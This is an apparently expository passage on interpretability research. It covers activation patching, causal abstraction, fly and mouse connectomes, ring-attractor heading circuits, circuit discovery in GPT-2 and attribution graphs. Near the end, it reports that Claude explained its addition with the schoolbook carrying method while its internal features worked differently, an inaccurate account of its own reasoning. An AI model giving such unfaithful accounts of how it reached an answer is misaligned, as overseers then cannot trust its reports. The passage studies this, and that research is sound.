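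Neighbouring layers also tend to cancel part of each other's output in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families, with a typical cosine similarity of about −0.2. They suggest this helps explain why steering often requires extreme strengths, since the next layer may remove part of what the researcher adds.

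### What to put in the component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution only if the replacement value is neutral, and zero often isn't. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false version. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the unit to zero on the false statement moves it from 2 below neutral to 4 below, which doubles its signal for "false". The average over many inputs is a better replacement only if it is near 4.

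An ablation can also remove just part of what a component does. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablates attention heads by making them attend equally to the current position and every earlier one. An ablated head can no longer attend to some of these positions more than others, but it still moves information between positions.

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real input, and the choice of input determines what the patch tests. If two sentences differ only in a name, patching between them shows which components carry information about the name. If the whole sentence is different, the effect could come from grammar, length or topic. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that how the input was corrupted could change which components appeared important. The paper recommends swapping tokens for similar ones, and reports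 tentative evidence that some other methods push the model into abnormal states.

The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting a component's normal value into a run on the altered input tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting its altered value into a normal run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results, for example when two components are both active on the normal input and both silent on the altered one.

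| The behaviour requires | Silencing one component in the normal run | Restoring one component in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either component | Behaviour continues, so it isn't necessary | Behaviour returns, so it is sufficient |
| Both components | Behaviour stops, so it is necessary | Behaviour doesn't return, so it isn't sufficient |

The first row describes a component with a backup.

The measure of success can change the result even when the patches are the same. Suppose two possible answers start with equal logits, and two components each add 2 to the correct answer's lead. Restoring one raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 88%, and then restoring the other raises it to 98%. Measured by probability, the first component appears almost four times as important, but only because it was restored first. The logit difference rises by 2 each time, which is why *How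 to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

### Swapping a value between two sums

Researchers can also test a specific claim about a component's role by predicting the exact output after a patch. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that one of its units holds the sum of the first two. The unit should then hold 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. In a test called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but gives the unit its value from 4 + 5 + 6. If the proposal is right, the network should add 9 to the third number, 3, and output 12.

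An answer of 12 supports the proposal but doesn't prove it. The second sum raises each number by 3, so a unit that held any two of the numbers would also give 12. Taking the value from 4 + 6 + 9 instead would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the unit holds | Answer with the value from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with the value from 4 + 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Something the output ignores | 6 | 6 |
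| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| First and second | 12 | 13 |
| First and third | 12 | 15 |
| Second and third | 12 | 16 |
| All three | 15 | 19 |

Researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

In the two swaps above, a unit that held the second and third numbers would score 50%. The score can also be too high if many of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. For example, if the value comes from 2 + 1 + 7, the first two numbers add up to 3 again, so the predicted answer is still 6, and a unit that does nothing would pass.

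### Causal abstraction and its limits

Starting in 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues made interchange interventions part of a general theory of explanation called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same output. This is a demanding test of a component's role because the explanation has to predict what happens after interventions as well as on normal inputs.

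A variable doesn't have to match a single unit. Let $s$ be the sum of the first two numbers and $c$ the third number, and suppose the network has two units:

$$u = 2s + c, \qquad v = s + 2c, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{3}(u + v) = s + c$$

For 1 + 2 + 3, the units $u$ and $v$ are both 9. For 4 + 5 + 6, $u$ is 24 and $v$ is 21. If either unit alone held the first sum, copying its value from the second problem into the first would change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. Copying $u$ gives 11 and copying $v$ gives 10, so neither unit holds it. But the combination $(2u - v)/3$ equals the first sum, $s$, and $(2v - u)/3$ equals the third number, $c$. Changing $s$ to 9 while keeping $c$ at 3 sets the units to 21 and 15, and the answer becomes 12. Researchers often use training to search for such combinations.

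They usually allow only linear combinations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and others, 2025), which also raised doubts about complex probes, argues that causal abstraction becomes trivial without such a restriction. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers but adds the second and third first, so it never calculates the sum of the first two. If each input produces a different activity pattern, a flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table. When the test calls for changing the sum of the first two numbers in 1 + 2 + 3 from 3 to 9, the mapping can supply the activity pattern for 1 + 8 + 3. The network already answers 12 for that input, so it passes the test for a calculation it doesn't do.

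The problem also appears in practice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports accuracies above 80% with nonlinear mappings fitted to randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this, but assumes networks encode variables linearly, so a real variable with a nonlinear code would fail the test. As with probes, a useful control is to fit the same type of mapping to an untrained network.

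Linear mappings can mislead in a different way, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose one unit is 1 for animals and −1 for other things but does not affect the output. A second unit controls the output but is always 0 on normal inputs. A house then gives the activity pattern (−1, 0) and a dog gives (1, 0). A search might choose the direction halfway between the two units. Patching the dog's value along that direction into the run on the house gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch activated the normally silent second unit, but the result appears to show that the network uses the animal signal. Patching the first unit alone would have left the output unchanged.

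## Reading circuits from the wiring of brains

An intervention can show that one group of neurons affects another without revealing the path the signal takes. A connectome narrows down the possible paths, because it lists which neurons have synapses onto which others. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the connectome of the adult fruit fly brain, the first completed for an adult animal since that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The fly brain has 139,255 neurons, compared with about 300 in the worm.

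### From slices to a wiring diagram

To make a connectome, technicians preserve the brain, stain its membranes with heavy metals so they show up under an electron microscope, and embed it in resin. A diamond knife then cuts the block into slices, which must be very thin because the finest branches of a neuron can be less than 100 nanometres wide. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the fly brain from slices 40 nanometres thick, imaged at 4 nanometres per pixel.

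The MICrONS project cut about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain into 27,972 slices (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts, day and night, for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would break the tracing of every neuron that crosses the gap. Five microscopes then took about six months to image the slices.

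Software aligns the images and corrects for folds and cracks. An artificial network estimates whether neighbouring pixels belong to the same cell, and another program uses these estimates to join pixels into three-dimensional pieces. It sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or merges two neurons into one, so people proofread the result on screen. Proofreading the fly brain took about 33 person-years. When proofreaders rechecked 826 of the finished neurons, the old and new versions matched at 99.2% by volume.

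Another network detects synapses and records which cell is on each side. In the mouse tissue, about 96% of the synapses it reported were real, and it found about 89% of the real ones.

Many synapses still haven't been assigned to a neuron on both sides, because proofreaders concentrate on the thick branches and leave many fine twigs unattached. In the fly brain, 93.7% of the sending sides of synapses belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sides do. If these were independent, about 42% (0.937 × 0.447) of the 130 million detected synapses would have both sides assigned. That is about 54 million, which agrees with the 54.5 million in the published connectome.

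The gaps matter less for strong connections, because fly neurons often connect through several synapses. If the connectome includes each synapse with a probability of 0.42, it will miss 58% of one-synapse connections but only 0.4% of ten-synapse connections. The second figure is too low, because one missing twig can remove several synapses at once. False synapses are also a problem. Dorkenwald and colleagues counted only connections with at least five synapses, which left 2.7 million.

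Two teams have since mapped the fly's brain together with its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped a female in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, and Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) mapped a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the male map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

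| Reconstruction | Neurons | Synapses | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million with both cells known | Whole brain |
| Female fly, brain and cord (June 2026) | 155,916 | Both cells known for 18% of those detected | Lacks the lamina, the first stage of vision, and the ganglion of the three small extra eyes |
| Male fly, brain and cord (September 2026) | 166,691 | 125 million | Fully proofread |
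| Mouse visual cortex, larger of two parts (2025) | 84,035 | 337 million detected | 1,433 neurons with proofread axons |

The mouse reconstruction is much less complete than the fly ones. The software traces dendrites, the branches that receive most synapses, well enough to assign about 99% of inputs to the right cell. Axons are thinner and need between 100 and 1,000 corrections each. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 corrections a week, so at 500 corrections per axon, proofreading all 84,035 neurons would take about 1,600 person-years. The project continues to add axons, most recently in a data release dated 27 June (MICrONS Explorer, 2026). Januszewski and Jain report that training the tracing software on synthetic neurons has made it faster and more accurate, which may help more than hiring proofreaders.

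The mouse data have a big advantage over the fly data because the team first recorded the same tissue in the living animal. They filmed the calcium signals of about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, and experts later manually matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to their recordings. An accompanying study found that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas.

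### Cell types as components

Researchers group the fly brain's 139,255 neurons into more than 8,400 types, with about 17 neurons per type on average, because nobody can understand that many neurons one by one. Bates and colleagues assigned types in the 2026 female fly connectome using software that compares the shapes of neurons' branches with those in earlier connectomes, and other programs that compare both shape and connections. They linked 147,846 neurons to a known type.

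Researchers can use connections to sort neurons that look alike into different types. In the fly's visual system, they can also check for gaps in coverage. Most types there cover the whole visual field, so a proposed type that leaves holes is probably wrong. Exceptions include a type with exactly two cells on each side of the brain, whose irregular shapes interlock.

Gene expression is harder to add because electron microscopy shows a neuron's structure but not which genes are active. Researchers have to measure gene expression in other neurons and match them to neurons in the reconstruction by shape and connections. One of the MICrONS studies did this for inhibitory neurons in the mouse.

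Cell types are useful components because they recur from one brain to another. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared two fly brains and found that connections that had more than 10 synapses or supplied more than 1% of a cell's input were highly conserved. The number of synapses varied a lot, and one type in a region needed for learning was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. Experimenters can also breed flies in which a single type carries a calcium indicator or a light-sensitive protein, so they can use living flies to test a circuit found in a dead fly's brain.

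Defining cell types by their connections risks circularity, because researchers can't then treat the types' distinct connections as independent evidence that the types are real. A whole cell may also be too large to treat as a single component. The fly's most connected neuron, CT1, has synapses onto 6,399 others, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that some large neurons should count as many compartments that work somewhat independently.

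### How a ring of neurons stores a heading

The fly's heading circuit is probably the best example of a wiring diagram that can be understood as a computation. The theory came before the wiring diagram. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) cites a series of models of rat cells that fire when the head points in a certain direction. Several of these models were ring attractors, in which each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest.

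A ring of eight cells shows how this works. Let $s_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is firing and 0 if it isn't. Each firing cell sends one unit of excitation to itself and to each neighbour, and half a unit of inhibition to every cell, so the input to cell $i$ is

$$I_i = s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j$$

A cell fires at the next step if its input is above zero. Suppose cells 3, 4 and 5 are firing. Cell 4 receives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and cells 3 and 5 receive 0.5, so all three keep firing. Cells 2 and 6 receive −0.5 and stay silent. This bump of activity lasts without outside input, and it could sit anywhere on the ring. Without the inhibition, cells 2 and 6 would start firing too, and activity would soon fill the ring.

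The circuit needs a second set of cells to move the bump. Each fires only if the fly is turning clockwise and the compass cell with the same number is firing, and sends 0.75 units of excitation to the next compass cell.

| Cell | Input, no turn (3–5 firing) | Input, first step of turn (3–5 firing) | Input, second step of turn (3–6 firing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
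| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

Cell 6 starts firing after the first step. Four firing cells produce more inhibition than three, which silences cell 3 after the second step. The bump has then moved from cells 3–5 to cells 4–6, and it keeps moving for as long as the turn lasts. A third set of cells, shifted the other way, handles anticlockwise turns.

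### The evidence for the ring

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged the compass neurons of flies walking on a ball. These neurons have their dendrites in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure near the middle of the brain, and a single bump of activity moved around it as the fly turned. The bump persisted when the fly stood still and continued to track its turns in darkness, so it was not just a visual response to a landmark. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other signs of a ring attractor in these recordings, such as the bump locking onto one of two competing landmarks.

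In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017), Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues also used imaging to identify the shifting cells, a second population whose activity depends on both heading and turning. The compass neurons send signals to these cells in another structure, the protocerebral bridge, and the cells send signals back to the ellipsoid body at a position shifted around the ring. Cells in one half of the bridge respond to clockwise turns and cells in the other half to anticlockwise turns.

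Researchers had to manipulate these cells to show that they cause the bump's behavior. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons at a chosen place on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as expected if the cells compete through inhibition. The same year, Jonathan Green and colleagues stimulated the shifting cells and moved the bump in the predicted direction. When they blocked the cells' output, the bump no longer tracked the fly's heading properly in the dark.

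Researchers had still mostly inferred the connections by looking at which neurons overlapped. Turner-Evans and colleagues then reconstructed part of the circuit with electron microscopy. In 2020 they reported the loops between compass and shifting cells that the theory required, along with some connections it had not predicted.

The case is so strong because each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the others. Imaging showed that the circuit represents heading, which the wiring diagram alone couldn't show, and the diagram addressed the possibility that the bump came from somewhere else. Details of the wiring also affect how the circuit performs. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the fly's circuit and the locust's, and found that both can act as ring attractors. The pattern of inhibition in the fly lets its circuit respond faster,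 while extra connections in the locust make its circuit more tolerant of noise.

But this was a favourable case, because the compass neurons form a physical ring, ordered by the headings they represent, and theorists already had a model to compare with it. In mammals, head-direction cells are spread over several brain regions, and according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), no one has yet been able to measure how they connect to each other.

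Wiring is harder to interpret when nobody knows what the circuit does. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly connectome to predict that six little-understood visual cell types detect the local orientation of a pattern. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test by recording from the cells. Dorkenwald and colleagues made a similar prediction from the wiring of the ocelli, three small extra eyes on top of the fly's head. Some neurons that control posture receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and a nearly equal amount of excitation from the one on the other side. These neurons should respond to the difference in brightness between the two sides, which could help the fly roll towards the light.

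### From wiring to activity

These predictions assume that a connection with more synapses has a stronger effect. That is a reasonable first guess, but a synapse's strength also depends on its receptors and on the receiving cell's ion channels, which electron microscopy doesn't measure. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Ten of each would cancel out in a simulation based on counts, but in the fly the inhibition might well be stronger. Whether a connection excites or inhibits is also partly a guess. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and researchers then assume that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. The fly connectome also omits electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells.

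A model can learn these missing values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types from the fly's motion pathways. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left only a few hundred unknown values for tens of thousands of neurons. The researchers adjusted these values until the network could detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neurons for this, yet the network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

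This is impressive evidence that wiring and a task can together predict activity. It doesn't show that wiring alone can, because the researchers also had to know that the circuit detects motion. Wiring may not be enough because the strength of a connection also matters. The self-exciting unit described earlier stored a bit when its connection to itself had a strength of 2 and lost it at 0.5, but a connectome might show the same synapse in both cases.

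Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many recordings it takes to settle such questions. They trained one simulated network to imitate another that had the same wiring but unknown cell properties. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) summarises this work as showing that wiring often allows many kinds of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which kind is correct. The number of recordings needed depends mainly on how many dimensions the activity has, and much less on the number of neurons.

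Researchers can learn more from each recording if they have a connectome, because one neuron's activity contains information about the cells that drive it. Suppose neuron C receives 10 synapses of unknown strength from A and 5 from B. If C responds with 20 when only A is active at a level of 1, each of A's synapses has an effect of 2. If C responds with 5 when only B is active at that level, each of B's synapses has an effect of 1. We have learned about the output of both cells by recording only C. This calculation assumes that the wiring is right and that the inputs add up, and an error in either assumption would cause errors in the result.

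### Signals outside the wiring diagram

The roundworm allows a more direct comparison because its connectome has been available since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while imaging activity across the worm's head. They measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs, counting each direction separately. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's anatomy.

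Part of the difference came from neuropeptides, which neurons can release outside synapses to reach cells they have no direct connection to. Randi and colleagues showed this with mutant worms in which this kind of release was impaired. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so not all of them are slow adjustments to a circuit that otherwise follows the wiring. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did. The mismatch between wiring and signaling is a serious limitation for connectomics, because the worm's connectome is the most complete of any animal's and even includes electrical synapses.

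*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using the fly brain's wiring as a first estimate of how neurons affect each other, then correcting that estimate by stimulating neurons and recording the results. The paper's analysis suggests that much of the brain's activity occurs in small groups of neurons, and that these groups have little effect on each other. Other analyses had emphasised the short paths between almost any two neurons, but a short path may carry only a weak signal. Stimulation experiments could show which description is more accurate.

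### Many settings for one rhythm

Even perfect measurements from one animal might not apply to another. The best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Part of this ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in sequence. A widely used model represents each kind as one cell and connects the three with seven inhibitory synapses.

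In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different synaptic strengths and cell properties. Only about 2%, or more than 400,000, reproduced the animals' rhythm on every measure, so the circuit's layout doesn't guarantee its output. Some of these produced almost identical rhythms with very different settings. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simpler model. The model's circuits all fired in the same order with similar timing, but 7 of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the permitted range.

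This is possible because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another. Suppose the rhythm requires two parameters whose product is 9. One crab might have 1 and 9, and another 9 and 1. Averaging them gives 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so a circuit with the average values would fail. Researchers who average measurements over several animals may therefore describe a circuit that no animal has.

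*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) finds that the model's rhythm tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in the cells' ion channels. This is a difficulty for connectomics because electron microscopy shows synapses but not the mix of ion channels.

Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the parameters that matter for the rhythm also differ two- to sixfold between real crabs. When her group made large changes to conditions such as temperature and acidity, the rhythm held up well in all the crabs. The differences between the animals' circuits showed only when the changes were extreme enough to make the rhythm break down.

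## Tracing circuits through artificial networks

The weights of an artificial network give the exact strength and sign of every connection, which a connectome does not, yet researchers still can't read a circuit directly from them. One reason is that almost every weight in an ordinary transformer is nonzero, and any head or unit can affect those in later layers through the residual stream. In the fly brain, by contrast, only about one in 7,000 possible connections has at least five synapses, the minimum that Dorkenwald and colleagues required, so the wiring diagram rules out most direct routes.

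The units also mix several features. In the earlier example of three features in two units, a later unit that detects feature B needs weights of −0.5 and 0.87, so it seems to depend on two separate things although it responds to one feature. Attention heads also recompute the links between token positions for every text, so some connections don't exist until the model receives an input. Researchers therefore run the model on chosen inputs and test which connections matter for one behaviour at a time.

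### From a behaviour to a circuit

Researchers start with a set of prompts that call for the same behaviour, an altered version of each prompt, and a metric, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They then decide what to count as a component. If they choose attention heads and MLP blocks, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges to consider.

To score an edge they use path patching, which is activation patching applied to one connection. Component $j$ receives component $i$'s output from the altered prompt, while everything else receives $i$'s normal output. The score is the fall in the metric $M$:

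$$s_{ij} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with edge } i \to j \text{ patched})$$

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a program called ACDC. It starts at the output, removes each edge whose score is close to zero, and follows the remaining edges upstream. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand. Barez and colleagues caution that its results depend on the score threshold and the order in which it removes edges. Other programs use gradient descent to learn which edges to remove. They usually find smaller circuits, but their results vary with training settings such as the learning rate.

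Researchers then have to work out what each remaining part does. A well-understood case is the induction circuit, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates it with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of the token there, "Sally". If this account is right, the later head should fail without the earlier one, and the circuit should work for any repeated pair of tokens, including nonsense.

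### Estimating effects with gradients

Testing 32,000 edges one by one takes 32,000 runs of the model, and larger models have far more edges. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{replacement}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation, and the last term, the gradient, is the rate at which the metric changes for small changes in the activation. The effect is the change in the metric, so a negative value means the patch harms the behaviour. One run on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

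The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly from the original activation to the replacement value, so it fails if the slope changes between them. Suppose the metric is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and a patch changes $a$ from −1 to 3. The true effect is 3, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at −1 is zero. For a patch from 1 to −3, the gradient at 1 is 1, so the estimate is −4, but the true effect is −1.

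Attention makes this problem worse. If a head compares two positions with scores of 10 and 0, it gives the first position 99.995% of the weight. Replacing the 10 with 0 would cut that to 50%. But the gradient at the original scores is close to zero, so attribution patching estimates a fall of less than 0.05 percentage points. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that this saturation causes the method to miss important components. They also found that it can miss a component that raises the metric by one route and lowers it by another, because small errors in estimating two large, opposing effects can hide the net effect.

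Averaging the gradient between the original value and the replacement improves the estimate. Between −1 and 3, the gradient of the ReLU is 0 for a quarter of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying by the distance gives $4 \times 0.75 = 3$, which is the true effect. The EAP-IG method applies this idea to edges by taking gradients at several steps between the two prompts. The result is still an approximation in a real model, so researchers are safest using it to shortlist edges and then patching those edges directly.

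### Testing the reduced circuit

To test a circuit $C$, researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit held at replacement values, such as those from the altered prompts. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

where $M(\varnothing)$ is the metric when every component has its replacement value. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. The score can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that oppose the answer. If three components add 3, 1 and −1 to the right answer's lead, the full model has a lead of 3 and a circuit of the first two has a lead of 4, for a faithfulness of 133%.

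A perfectly faithful circuit can still leave out a backup. If a main head adds 3 to the lead and a backup adds 3 only when the main head is missing, a circuit that includes the main head produces the same lead with or without the backup.

| Heads ablated | Full model | Circuit with the main head only | Circuit with both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Main | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Main and backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

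Completeness requires the circuit $C$ to respond as the full model does when researchers remove any set $K$ of the circuit's components, so that $|M(C \setminus K) - M(\text{full} \setminus K)|$ is always small. The circuit with only the main head fails this test in the second row.

Minimality requires every component to make a difference in at least one such situation. The backup meets this requirement because removing it changes nothing at first but lowers performance by 3 once the main head has been removed. Checking either property in full is impractical. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so researchers test a sample or search for the worst cases.

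### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced these three tests in 2022, in the study that became the template for later work on circuits. They used sentences like the earlier "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", in which the missing name is the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the other name in over 99% of them, by an average of 3.56 logits. The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

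| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record that the name has appeared before |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repeated name by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", pick up the record of the repeat and steer the name movers away from "John" |
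| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the same job if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The model detects which name occurs twice, excludes it and outputs the other. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. A smaller circuit came closer to the full model's figure but failed the completeness test, which shows that faithfulness isn't enough. The larger circuit also fell short on completeness. When the researchers searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, they found one that left the circuit and the full model about 3 logits apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference.

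They also used the circuit to predict mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" repeats the other name as well, which should disrupt a mechanism that detects repeats. With the added sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases, compared with less than 1% without it.

That was a good prediction, but the model still got most of those sentences right, which the simple algorithm can't explain. In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that the same heads handled sentences with both names repeated, with some additional connections from the input. So for these sentences, the list of heads was more accurate than the description of what they compute.

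In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues revised the role of one of the negative name movers, which had been labeled by what it did on one kind of sentence. They showed that the head has a more general job that has little to do with names. If earlier layers already predict a token that appears earlier in the text, the head lowers that token's logit.

The 87% is also less reliable than it looks. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers run the test, and that paraphrasing the prompts can change which edges EAP-IG selects. The circuit may therefore partly reflect peculiarities of the examples used to find it.

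Their remedy is to run the search many times, each time on a random part of the example set, and keep only the components that it selects nearly every time. This gives a guarantee. Suppose each run drops every example with probability 0.9, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. Changing five examples can affect only the runs that include at least one of them, which is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. The component must therefore still appear in more than 54% of runs, a majority. In general, if $p$ is the probability of dropping an example and $\tau$ is the required share of runs, the guarantee covers

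$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes. On language tasks that included the indirect-object sentences, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers a few changes to an example set, but not a misleading cue that all the examples share. A search that used only photographs of crocodiles on land could reliably return a circuit that depends on land.

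### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks is coarse, because one block may handle thousands of features. SAEs extract features from activations, but not the steps by which a block turns some features into others. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the block itself. It reads the block's input $h^{\text{in}}$ and predicts its output through a large layer of mostly inactive features $z$:

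$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that persists through ten layers then appears once in the circuit instead of ten times.

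In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders and called the result a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer transformer, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the texts. They therefore built a local version for each prompt they studied. It copies the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and adds an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The local version matches the original exactly on that prompt only because the error terms make up any difference, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

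The corrections make the arithmetic simple. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes between them. Suppose a feature receives 3 from one earlier feature, −0.5 from another and 0.8 from error terms. Its total input is 3.3, of which about a quarter comes from something the transcoders couldn't explain. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these edges, from the tokens of the prompt to the model's answer.

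One of the clearest graphs shows Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features that responded to "capital" promoted the name of a capital city. The Texas and capital features both fed into features that promoted "Austin", so the model seemed to identify the state before the city. A weaker edge also ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

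The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test the explanation in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap would not be expected to produce California's capital if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

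Another graph showed that Claude added 36 and 59 differently from how it said it did. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

Anthropic's team reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are the successes. Understanding the graph for even a short prompt could take a person several hours. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so if the important step is how an attention head selects tokens, a graph can show what information the head moved but not why it attended to those tokens.

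The computing power required is another obstacle. A full set of cross-layer transcoders needs a separate decoder for every pair of earlier and later layers. By Barez and colleagues' formula, a set for GPT-2 small with 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream would need about 1.7 billion weights, nearly 14 times as many as the model itself has. Training a set for Google's Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 GPU-hours, and few groups have published analyses with the method.

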